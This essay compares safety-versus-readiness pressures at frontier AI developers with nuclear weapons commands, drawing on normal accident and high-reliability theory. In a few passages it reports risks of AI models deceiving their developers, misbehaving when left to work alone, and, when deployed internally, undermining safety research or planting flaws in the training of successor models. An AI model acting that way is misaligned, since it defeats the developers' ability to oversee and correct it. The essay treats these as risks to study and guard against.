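# Safety and Readiness in Frontier AI Developers, Compared with Nuclear Weapons Commands

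## Background: what it means to be safe and ready

### The always/never dilemma

Political leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order a strike and never to go off otherwise. Steps that serve one demand tend to weaken the other, a problem known as the always/never dilemma. The companies that build the most capable AI models face two similar demands. They have to move quickly, often to meet a deadline that a rival has in effect set, with a technology that could do serious harm.

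Peter Feaver, the political scientist who named the dilemma, told a Senate committee why leaders insist on both readiness and safety (*USE OF NUCLEAR WEAPONS AUTHORITY*, 2017). If an adversary believes that a well-designed first strike could leave the US arsenal unusable, it has a reason to strike first and early in a crisis. The United States therefore spends enormous sums on communications and training so that a president would still have a usable option after a devastating attack. Leaders also want high assurance against accidental or unauthorized use, because a single unintended detonation might begin an escalation that threatens civilization.

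In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of US nuclear commands, Scott Sagan writes that political leaders had asked the commands for the impossible. Commanders had to be able to destroy an enormous variety of targets in the Soviet Union at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, whether the United States struck first or had already suffered a nuclear attack. They also had to do this without ever having a serious weapon accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorized use. Milan quotes the passage in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

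A coded lock makes a nuclear weapon safer but can also make it less ready. A permissive action link, or PAL, blocks a weapon's firing mechanism until someone enters the right code. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, developed it because the Kennedy administration wanted more assurance that nobody could use the weapons shared with NATO allies without the president's consent. The lock stops a thief or a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal crew that has received a valid order without the code. This is a realistic worry because, as Narang (2019) points out in *A NEW FRAMEWORK FOR THINKING ABOUT REGIONAL NC3?*, communications are vulnerable and a central authority cannot count on getting codes through during a war.

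Specialists say a force fails safe if it stays inert when no instruction arrives from the center, and fails deadly if the people holding the weapons can then fire them on their own. Feaver adds a worse version of failing safe, called failing "impotent", in which leaders want to use the force and cannot. The weapons stay unused in both cases, so distinguishing a working lock from a failure of deterrence requires knowing whether there was a valid order.

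Procedures involve the same trade-off as hardware. Many nuclear states require two people to agree at certain steps, which *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) describes as a way of dividing the ability to act. The rule makes one deranged person less dangerous, but it also means that one missing officer can delay a lawful launch. Leaders can instead let lower commanders fire without further permission. This gives an enemy less reason to launch a surprise attack on the capital, but makes it more likely that someone confused in battle will use a weapon without orders.

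Everyone would know about an accidental detonation, but leaders may not see in peacetime that a force would fail to launch, because nobody gives the order. Narang notes that no state can fully test a system for retaliating after a nuclear attack until the attack has come. Commanders rely instead on drills and response times, which give them frequent evidence of how ready the force appears. Safety has no comparable routine measure. A weapon that came close to an accident yesterday may look exactly as it did the day before, and risk can build up for years among people who have grown complacent. Feaver describes the history of nuclear control as one of occasional discoveries that a risk was larger than anyone had understood, with "far too many close calls" that the public learned of later.

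### Readiness, safety and reliability

Readiness is the ability to act at short notice. For a nuclear command that means launching when ordered, and for an AI developer it means releasing or using a competitive model on schedule. Safety is freedom from serious unintended harm. Both differ from reliability, which means performing a function when someone wants it performed.

A bomb that explodes every time its crew follows the correct procedure, but also explodes if a crane drops it, is perfectly reliable and very unsafe. US weapons carry sensors that inhibit detonation unless the weapon has gone through the physical sequence of a real delivery, including spin and a change in altitude. These sensors make the bomb safer, but if one sticks and inhibits detonation during a real delivery, the bomb is no longer reliable, even though it is as safe as before.

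With an AI model, the difference between safety and reliability is easier to miss, because a model that makes fewer mistakes feels safer to its users. But if a user wants to make a nerve agent, a model that answers every chemistry question correctly is dangerous because its answers are correct. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, told prospective investors that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people seeking chemical or biological weapons. A filter that blocks such answers improves safety, but like the coded lock, it lowers reliability when it also turns away a toxicologist with an honest question.

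Writers on AI often treat safety and readiness as the same thing. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, describes a spectrum from unreliable outputs to autonomous systems that pursue aims their makers never intended. That grouping is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but it misleads when a company offers a falling error rate as evidence that serious harm has become less likely.

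### The developers and the path to release

At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google (which makes Gemini). Meta and SpaceX also train large models. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. The group of frontier developers has no fixed boundary, since "frontier" only means the most capable models at a given time. A wider group of companies has adopted safety frameworks, which are rules on testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that eleven other companies have adopted such rules since Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023.

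A model goes through several stages before its public release, though these overlap in practice. The first is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a vast body of writing. This takes weeks or months and costs many millions of dollars. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions, carry out long tasks and refuse some requests. Safety work can delay even the start of pre-training. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, Anthropic delayed the pre-training of a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its defenses against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If staff later discover that a model has learned to deceive them, they may have to repeat part of the training, which can be more expensive than a delay at the start.

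Testing comes next, though some of it goes on throughout. Staff and outside specialists check whether the model can help with hacking or weapons, whether it misbehaves when left to work alone, and whether its safeguards hold. After a worrying result, staff usually have to confirm it, build a safeguard, and then test that safeguard. External review takes more time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, has sections on risk reports and on external review, including how to select reviewers and what timing and access they get. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, a sign that the company's safety rules are hard to separate from its race with rivals.

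Companies often deploy a new model internally while they are still testing it, mainly to write software and do research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. The company told investors that a misaligned model (one whose behavior departs from what its makers intend) could undermine that work or plant flaws in the training of later models. Suspending a model's internal use over a safety finding delays both its release and the work on its successor. Outsiders also have the least information about a model at this stage, and CNAS warns that internal use creates risks that governments will find difficult to manage.

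Then senior managers decide on release. They can release the model on schedule, restrict what it will do, offer it only to selected customers, postpone it or withhold it. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April 2026 after it proved able to find a dangerous number of unknown software flaws. Developers usually publish a model with a system card, which is a report on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Writing the card takes some time, but its larger effect is to set an end date for testing. If a strange result turns up in the last days, managers must either delay the release or publish before the result is explained.

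### Pressures for speed

The most immediate pressure is a rival's new model. In September 2026 Anthropic was considering a release to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, shortly after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) relies on three unnamed people, so it shows at most that the company considered the release. Anthropic's third-quarter results may help explain why. Revenue rose 45 percent in three months to $16.8 billion, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called that poor growth and attributed it partly to a period when competitors had better models. He also reads the company's prospectus as ruling out a unilateral slowdown.

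Investors add to the pressure on frontier developers. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, selling 980 million at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). SpaceX had raised $75 billion when it listed in June. By 1 December, OpenAI had delayed its listing to the first half of 2027 and was seeking at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest in a larger plan, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. Reluctant investors can put as much pressure on a company as eager ones, because a developer that still has to raise money has even more need of an impressive model.

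Developers are selling shares because they have large bills to pay. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and argues that developers can profit from this spending only by outpacing one another. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power alone at roughly $800 billion.

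Customers can strengthen or weaken a developer's incentive to be safe. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be cautious buyers with their own reasons to want safe products, while consumers often cannot judge the risks and bear only part of the harm. Some buyers can also switch to open-weight models, which may be cheaper to run. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue.

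Governments also push developers toward both readiness and safety. American officials want to stay ahead of China. CNAS observes that this aim can lead developers to set aside worries about misuse and loss of control, but that pausing until every risk is resolved could give up the lead. President Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" In February 2026 he announced that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to permit all lawful uses. The uses it ruled out included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides were still in court in the fall. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "political backlash" over its stance on safety (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). California, New York and the European Union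 have pushed toward caution, with rules for frontier AI built on the kind of safety framework that developers first wrote for themselves.

Much of this evidence comes from a prospectus, and lawyers write the risk section partly to protect the company from later lawsuits. A long list of dangers there is weak evidence of how staff behave when a deadline is near, but it does show that the company's leaders knew of the conflict and expected it to cost money.

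### The question

Three things inside an organization affect whether it accepts a delay to act on a safety finding. The first is its working goals, meaning what managers count as success from week to week. The second is its rewards, specifically whose bonus, budget or standing suffers if a launch is delayed and whose suffers if a test isn't thorough. The third is authority, meaning who can stop a launch or a release and who can overrule that person.

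Formal authority is the easiest of these to observe, and Anthropic has an unusual amount of it on paper. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *FORM S-1 REGISTRATION STATEMENT* (2026) describes a trust that generally elects and removes a majority of the board and whose members are to have no financial stake. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. These arrangements do not determine what happens lower in the organization. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to use a nuclear weapon, held near the top, from the ability to use it, held by crews far below. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which tighter rules from above give subordinates a stronger incentive to find ways around them that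 their superiors do not know about or fully understand.

The question does not assume that anyone is careless or stupid, or wants an accident. Sagan held that the problems he found in the nuclear commands were "not the product of incompetent organizations" and that the commands did better than anyone should reasonably have expected. High-reliability theorists think better organization could have removed the danger, while normal accidents theorists think some systems will produce serious accidents whatever their operators do. Cases in which people had to choose between a safety concern and a deadline can help decide between these views, provided the record shows who made the choice, what they knew, and what they lost by it.

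## Two theories of accidents and the field studies behind them

Both theories go back to the accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, where a reactor lost cooling water in March 1979 and more than half of its core melted. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, and Todd La Porte, a political scientist, both took part in the inquiry that President Carter ordered, as Bourrier recounts in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (2011). Perrow wanted to know why a plant full of safety equipment had come so close to disaster. A few years later, La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley asked why other organizations that looked just as likely to fail had avoided failure.

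### Perrow's argument

*Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia article on his theory, starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. There can be faults in the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment. Engineers know this, so they add backups, buffers and alarms, which deal with almost any failure that happens alone.

The next premise is that small failures sometimes coincide and interact in ways that no designer foresaw and no training covered. The safeguards don't fit the situation, and the operators can't tell what is going on. If the process also moves quickly and has little slack, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow concludes that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however well people run it. He calls such an accident "normal" because it follows from the nature of the system,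 not because it is common.

Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes his main example. The trouble probably began when a faulty check valve let water into the equipment that purifies the plant's feedwater. The normal flow of water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup flow could not replace it because workers had left two valves closed after a routine test. In this reactor design, the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in rival designs. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then it stuck open and cooling water began to escape.

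The control room indicator for that valve read "closed" because it registered only the command to close, not the valve's actual position. Meanwhile pressure was falling in the core and rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system. No gauge measured the water level in the core. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, which can damage the plant, so they cut back the pumps that were automatically injecting cooling water. This made the accident much worse. So many alarms were going off that the operators had to silence some, and the computer printout at one point ran an hour and a half behind. About two hours in, someone who had just arrived saw what the others had missed, and Perrow credits that person with saving the rest of the core. By his count, four failures had combined, and the operators could easily have handled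 any one of them on its own.

Perrow's own evidence makes it hard to accept his 1981 claim that nobody could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. Eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the pumps, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity, and its operators found the fault before it harmed the core. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, proposed in a memo that the company warn every plant with this equipment. The memo reached a manager in customer services, who did nothing about it for months. When a colleague eventually asked him about it at the water cooler, he said, roughly, that there was no problem, and the colleague was unsure which problem he meant. The company sent out the warning only after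 the accident.

Perrow argues that the manager's priorities were reasonable given what he knew. His office was busy with new safety requirements from the regulator, and American plants were sending that regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events every year. This one stood out only because of the accident. Even operators who had read the memo would have had to recognize, during an emergency, that they were in the situation it described. Several months after the accident, operators at another plant followed the new instructions, which turned out to be dangerous, and experts revised them to be closer to the old ones.

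The reversal is the strongest part of Perrow's argument, because experts had trouble finding the right lesson even after intense study. But Davis-Besse was a near miss with almost the same sequence of events, and an engineer had understood it and written it down. The case supports a weaker claim than Perrow's, that an organization that receives thousands of warnings will fail to act on some that matter. Perrow later wrote that people at the plant's operating company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. By then his argument was that an accident would have come eventually even if they had tried hard.

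### Complexity, coupling and control

A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can readily see. Typical signs are components that serve several others, feedback loops between units, and operators who rely on indirect readings of a process they only partly understand. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from a late stage to warm an earlier one has such a feedback loop. An assembly line, an example of what Perrow calls a "linear" system, has no such loop, so a breakdown in the middle will not combine in a surprising way with one near the end.

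Coupling describes how little slack a system has. In a tightly coupled system, the steps follow a fixed order and cannot wait, only one method works, and the only backups are those the designers planned. In a loosely coupled system, people can postpone a step, change the order or find a substitute. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, since people can understand why it failed even if they cannot stop the water. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments interact in unplanned ways, but someone can cover for an absent teacher, and a dean can retract a bad decision. Perrow expects normal accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, among which he includes nuclear plants, aircraft, space missions and nuclear weapons.

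These two properties call for opposite kinds of control. A fast process with a fixed sequence favors centralization, because someone with a view of the whole system has to make decisions that everyone else carries out at once. When small failures interact unexpectedly, only the people closest to the equipment can work out what is happening, and they need the freedom to act on it, which favors decentralization. Perrow doubted that an organization could do both. He found that risky systems usually leaned too far toward central control, which designers and managers tend to prefer, but he also accepted that a quick response from the center has advantages.

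He proposes changing the technology. He notes that Canadian reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient, and that American utilities scaled up a small naval design to save money. Where an accident could kill hundreds of people at once, he wants society to redesign the system, shrink it or give it up.

Production pressure is a secondary factor in normal accident theory. In the purest kind of normal accident, nobody is in a hurry and nobody does anything seriously wrong. Pressure causes more small failures, which gives them more chances to combine. It also causes ordinary, preventable accidents, and Perrow counts the Challenger explosion, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill among these. So if an AI developer skipped a test to meet a deadline and the model then caused the harm that the test would have caught, that would be evidence of goal conflict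 (competition between safety and other aims). It would be little help in judging whether some accidents are unavoidable.

Perrow also explains why dangerous systems can run for decades without a catastrophe. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but the wind, weather and nearby population never combined as they had at Bhopal. A long record without disaster may therefore be due in large part to luck.

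### The Berkeley field studies

La Porte had been an attack pilot in the Marine Corps. In the mid-1980s he began looking for organizations that did dangerous work but almost never had a serious accident. He worked with Gene Rochlin, a physicist by training, and Karlene Roberts, who studied organizational behavior. The group chose the US air traffic control system, the electricity operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the *Enterprise* and the *Carl Vinson*. It later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

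The project opened with a one-day workshop aboard the *Carl Vinson*, where managers from the different organizations found that they faced similar challenges. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value, because a researcher has to know the basics of an organization before asking useful questions about it. So over three years, three senior researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time to observe the crews and learn jobs on the ships. One might work on the flight deck while another observed the bridge and a third learned from the tower how the crew launched and recovered aircraft. They spread out so that no single person's impressions would dominate, and typed up their notes every few hours when the pace allowed. Bourrier points out that the group published little else about its methods, which makes it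 hard for others to check or repeat the work.

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts write in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that they had expected aircraft carriers to run on strict rules, formal orders and a steep hierarchy. The hierarchy existed on paper, but they found that day-to-day work was far more flexible. Flight operations were so complex that no one, on or off the ship, could know every task involved, so each group had to know its own part and stay in constant contact with the others.

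During routine work, rank determined who made decisions, but in emergencies and at busy times decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. Senior officers monitored their subordinates' decisions and stepped in only when they saw something about to go wrong. Crews trained continuously, and one crew member watched while another carried out a task. The ships had twenty different communication devices, from radios to telephones powered by the speaker's voice.

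High-reliability theory grew out of these observations. Its proponents believe that organizations can keep hazardous work almost free of serious accidents if leaders put safety first, people and equipment back each other up, training builds a common culture, and everyone learns from small errors. The common culture is also their answer to Perrow's dilemma about control. People who have absorbed the same goals and training can act consistently without waiting for orders, which gives the organization some of the benefits of central control.

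Later researchers condensed the findings into five habits, and *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) applied them to AI. One habit is a preoccupation with failure, which leads staff to treat a quiet period as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. Another is letting anyone raise an alarm and halt operations. Dietterich, a computer scientist, concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot follow these habits. His example was face recognition in police body cameras, because an officer confronting someone who may be armed has no time to check whether a match is false.

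### What the good records depended on

All of this is easier when an organization knows its technology well. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organizations worked with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Leveson, Dulac and colleagues focus on this phrase in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). Air traffic control had barely changed in 30 years, they write, and carriers had seen only a few major innovations in about 75 years. If the staff already understand nearly everything that can happen, ordinary safety engineering will remove most of the danger, so the hard cases are those in which the staff lack that understanding.

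The Berkeley researchers saw the carriers differently. In the abstract of their study, they describe flight operations at sea as having the "least stable environment" of any activity they had examined, and the greatest tension between safety and efficiency. Both views can be right, because the weather and the pace of flying change by the hour while the catapults and arresting gear stay the same for years. Frontier developers are worse off in this respect, because they replace their central technology every few months and nobody fully understands any version of it.

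Having a second person watch the first, training continuously and maintaining twenty ways to communicate are also very expensive, and none of them adds to output on an ordinary day. A navy in peacetime can absorb the cost, and it can cancel flights in bad weather without losing customers. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) contrasts this with NASA, whose budget could change dramatically from one year to the next and which felt pressure to fly more missions to justify its funding. The Berkeley group never counted NASA as a high-reliability organization.

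Outsiders also watched these organizations closely. Two of Rochlin's criteria for a high-reliability organization are that it must stay safe to be allowed to continue, and that others will notice and criticize any lapse almost immediately. Passengers and airlines notice when air traffic control performs badly, but very few people outside an AI developer can see how its staff use an unreleased model.

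Leveson and colleagues add that, in most of these organizations, safety hardly competed with other goals. Air traffic control exists largely to keep aircraft apart, and the researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when the main aim was to launch and land planes safely. In war, speed would have counted for more. Most organizations have a mission other than safety, and their managers may not reward the safety they say they want. Before the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a deadline for the International Space Station. Later researchers in the Berkeley tradition take this problem more seriously. Roberts describes a study by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai that recommends continuous bargaining over priorities and incentives that reward both efficiency and safety. But the original studies offer little evidence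 that this advice works under commercial pressure.

### Normalization of deviance

The Berkeley team focused on how the organizations it studied worked at the time, while Perrow focused on the structure of technical systems. Neither paid much attention to how standards shift over years in which nothing goes wrong. Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied such shifts at NASA.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after a cold-weather launch in January 1986, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its boosters. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that she first thought the disaster was the work of "amoral, calculating managers" who launched despite knowing about the flaws. She changed her mind when she studied the rules and found that the apparent violations were, as she told Times Higher Education, "actions completely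 consistent with NASA rules".

Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. Each time, they examined the damage, judged the risk acceptable and carried on, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from safety norms because nothing has gone wrong yet.

A deliberate gamble is different because the gambler still believes in the danger. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* calls the familiar version the "amoral calculator" model, in which a manager breaks a rule because the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Perrow has a similar category, the "calculated risk" accident. His example is a 1973 ruling by the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear regulator, that existing reactors did not need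 a backup emergency shutdown system because adding one would cost too much. The commissioners knew what they were leaving out, whereas the people who approved Challenger no longer saw the O-ring damage as a reason to stop by the time of the launch.

Heavier penalties might deter people who knowingly take risks, but they would do little to change the behavior of people who sincerely think they are following the rules. Those people need someone to compare today's standard with the original one. The two patterns also leave different records. A knowing risk may leave a memo that weighs the danger against the schedule, while normalization leaves a series of anomalies, each with a reasonable explanation and a slightly looser limit.

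In practice, people can accept a risk deliberately and later stop noticing it. Dulac and colleagues report that the shuttle program had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, each allowing flights before engineers had completely resolved a potential problem. The shuttle had just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, though some had backups. Someone had to approve each waiver, so each looks like a deliberate choice, but with thousands in force, it is hard to believe that anyone still saw a new one as a risk.

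*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) uses gradual drift to reconcile the two theories. In this account, which comes from earlier work on industrial accidents, an organization starts with sound practices and slowly departs from them as staff find quicker ways to work. It stays safe until an unusual event requires close coordination that staff no longer know how to provide. Such drift preceded an incident over northern Iraq in which two American fighters shot down two friendly helicopters in clear weather. The sequence is plausible, but the reconciliation also lets high-reliability theorists explain away any accident by saying that the organization must have stopped being highly reliable beforehand.

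### Criticisms and replies

Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, complains that Perrow's concepts are ill-defined, and Perrow's early work supports the complaint. In 1981 he used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as if they meant the same thing, and separated them only later. Rochlin and colleagues described aircraft carriers as organizations that work under tight coupling. Leveson and colleagues call the same ships loosely coupled, because the crew has many ways to delay or divert a plane. They also dispute Perrow's classification of space missions, arguing that spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. As long as specialists disagree about whether carriers are tightly coupled, the ships' safety record can't count for or against the theory.

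Perrow admitted in a footnote that he may sometimes have judged how tightly coupled an industry was from how often it had accidents, which would make his argument circular. Assessing an industry's design before looking at its accident record would avoid this problem. Perrow cites research by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry, and says it supports his theory. This is the right kind of test, but it covers only one industry, and the judgment that it supports the theory is Perrow's own.

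Hopkins also argues that the theory covers very few accidents. Perrow agrees that normal accidents are rare and that component failures, which people can prevent, are far more common. He thinks normal accidents still matter because in some systems a single accident would be intolerable. Hopkins's objection to adding group interests and power to the theory, as Sagan and other scholars have done, is harder to answer. He says this replaces the theory rather than extending it. If a unit compromised safety to protect its budget, complexity and coupling may have had nothing to do with the outcome. Similarly, evidence that managers at an AI developer overruled their safety staff would count against high-reliability theory's optimism about leadership, but it would not show that accidents are inevitable in Perrow's sense.

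Accident rates do not fit Perrow's categories well either. Leveson and colleagues note that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and that airliners have a remarkably low accident rate, though Perrow puts both among the most vulnerable systems. Mining, which he considers relatively safe from normal accidents, has always been dangerous. This criticism is partly mistaken, because Perrow was predicting one kind of accident, not the total number. But he still has to explain why that kind is so rare. His remarks on Bhopal offer an explanation, but it would fit almost any safety record.

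High-reliability theory has its own problem with definitions. Leveson and colleagues argue that the Berkeley researchers treated reliability and safety as the same thing and assumed that an organization would have no accidents if every person and part performed as specified. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is a counterexample. Its legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during descent, which engineers knew was normal. The software was specified to treat such a signal as a landing, so it shut down the engines too early. The legs and software both worked as specified, but nobody had considered how they would affect each other. Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow makes a similar mistake by defining accidents as the result of failures.

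Rochlin worried about the name from early on and would have preferred "reliability-seeking". The criticism applies more to the theory's vocabulary than to the practices it describes. A sailor who breaks a rule to prevent a crash is unreliable by an engineer's definition, but the Berkeley researchers were right to want such people on a flight deck. Dulac and colleagues, among the theory's harshest critics, accept that carriers have a very strong safety culture and that other organizations should copy many aspects of it.

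They are less impressed by the sailor who can abort a landing. That authority works because the sailor can only stop a landing, not order one, and stopping is almost always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing can fly into the path of a plane taking off from a crossing runway, and several have come too close. Delegating the power to stop therefore makes sense only where stopping is safe. For an AI developer, it probably is safe before a release, when a delay costs money but rarely hurts anyone, but it may not be once hospitals or security teams depend on the model.

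The most serious objection to the Berkeley studies is that the researchers picked organizations with excellent records and then described what those organizations did. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the practices caused the records. Roberts, one of the founders, concedes that most research in the field still selects cases this way. She also tells a story, probably apocryphal, about an army gun crew in which one man always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the First World War explained that he was holding the horses. Some of the practices the team saw on the carriers may have been equally useless.

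In the researchers' defense, they set out to describe how such organizations work, not to prove what makes them safe. Naval aviation's history also allows a rough comparison over time. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, so its record was not always good. But ships, aircraft and landing systems changed over the same decades, and the figures don't separate the effects of better organization from those of better equipment.

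Perrow has noticed the same flaw in the study of failure. Investigators find two suspicious conditions at a plant that blew up and blame them for the explosion, but they don't visit the plants that had both conditions and never had an accident. His own theory was based on accidents, while the Berkeley theory was based on successes. It would be more informative to study similar organizations that faced the same hazard when only some of them had trouble.

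### Where AI developers belong

Perrow classifies research and development firms, like universities, as complex but loosely coupled. Researchers interact in unexpected ways, and when an experiment fails they can repeat it or try something else. AI developers looked much like this ten years ago. Their three main activities now differ enough that they need to be judged separately.

Training is very complex. Staff can't read a model's abilities or motives directly from its weights, so they infer them from tests, the kind of indirect information that misled the operators at Three Mile Island. A flaw in the data can affect every product built on the model. But training is loosely coupled, because engineers save copies of the model along the way and can stop, go back to an earlier copy and start again. Anthropic postponed one training run by more than a month over security. A pause is expensive,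 but the system doesn't fail while people decide what to do. Managers may well feel that they cannot wait, but that is production pressure, whereas tight coupling is a property of the process itself.

Internal deployment adds further complexity because the model works on the system that produces and checks models. It may write the code for a test, help interpret the result and then help train its successor. If the same model writes and reviews code, a single blind spot can let an error through both steps, which is a common-mode failure.

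How tightly coupled this work is depends largely on how much time people have to catch an error before other work builds on it. Infobae (2026), citing a securities filing, reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and that the amount of code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The second figure is more relevant to coupling, because the first shows dependence on one source more than it shows speed. If checking a day's new code took someone an hour in 2024, checking 45 times as much with the same care would take 45 hours. Engineers must therefore be reading selectively or relying on automated tests and other models, and either way there is less human attention between one step and the next.

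Research is moving in the same direction. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models, and code volume is a crude measure, but changes this large are unlikely to be an artifact of measurement. They also make substitution harder, which is another of Perrow's signs of tight coupling. If a safety finding forced the company to suspend its main model, most of its coding would slow down or stop unless an older model could take over.

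Coupling is therefore tightening inside at least this developer, and internal deployment is moving from the university's category toward the nuclear plant's. It has not fully reached that category, because people can still halt an agent, reject a change or restore an earlier version of the code. None of these figures measures how far an error typically spreads before someone finds it.

Public release exposes a model to more people and more software than any test can cover, so complexity is high here too. Coupling depends on the kind of release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model within hours if it notices the problem. Releasing to a few selected customers first gives it more time. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Models that act as agents also remove a buffer, because no user reads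 the output before the model acts on it.

How far the damage would spread then depends on the systems around the model. Perrow had feared that computer failures at the start of 2000 might set off a worldwide normal accident. The failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. This gives some reason to expect that a single flawed model would not bring down everything connected to it. But people knew the date of the 2000 problem years ahead, and the failures occurred in many separate systems after an enormous repair effort. When thousands of companies use the same model, a flaw in it reaches all of them at once and without warning.

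Both theories allow for long periods without a serious accident, so it is more useful to compare what they predict about everyday behavior.

| | Normal accidents theory | High-reliability theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Leadership** | Even sincere leaders cannot foresee how failures will combine, and their stated priorities often give way to production and group interests | Leaders who put safety first, and pay for it, can keep serious accidents extremely rare |
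| **Redundancy** | Backups add complexity, encourage risk-taking and may fail together | Overlapping people and equipment catch errors that one person or part would miss |
| **Culture** | Training prepares people for accidents that someone has already imagined, and no culture fully resolves the conflict between central and local control | Shared training and goals let people near the problem act quickly without losing coordination |
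| **Learning from near misses** | Warnings get lost among false alarms, investigators blame operators, and the lessons may be wrong | Staff report small errors, study them and change their practices before a serious accident |

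## What declassified records of nuclear alerts show

### A hard test

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan used declassified archives to find out how the US nuclear commands' backups, training and responses to error had worked in everyday practice, and compared the results with each theory's predictions. Purcell writes in a review that the book "competitively tests" the theories on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the early warning system and the crash of a bomber near Thule, Greenland. Sagan also uses an alert in 1973 to check whether the commands had learned from their mistakes.

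Sagan chose these forces because they should have favored high-reliability theory. The commands were well funded, their staff were highly disciplined, and they already understood how terrible an accident would be. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2003), his published debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, Sagan calls the United States a "tough test" of his pessimistic view because its military was very professional and under firm civilian control. If safety problems were common there, he expected them to be worse elsewhere. According to teaching slides from UNESP, a Brazilian university, during the study Sagan revised his earlier beliefs that a serious US nuclear accident was very unlikely, that redundancy gave enough protection, and that organizations learn by trial and error.

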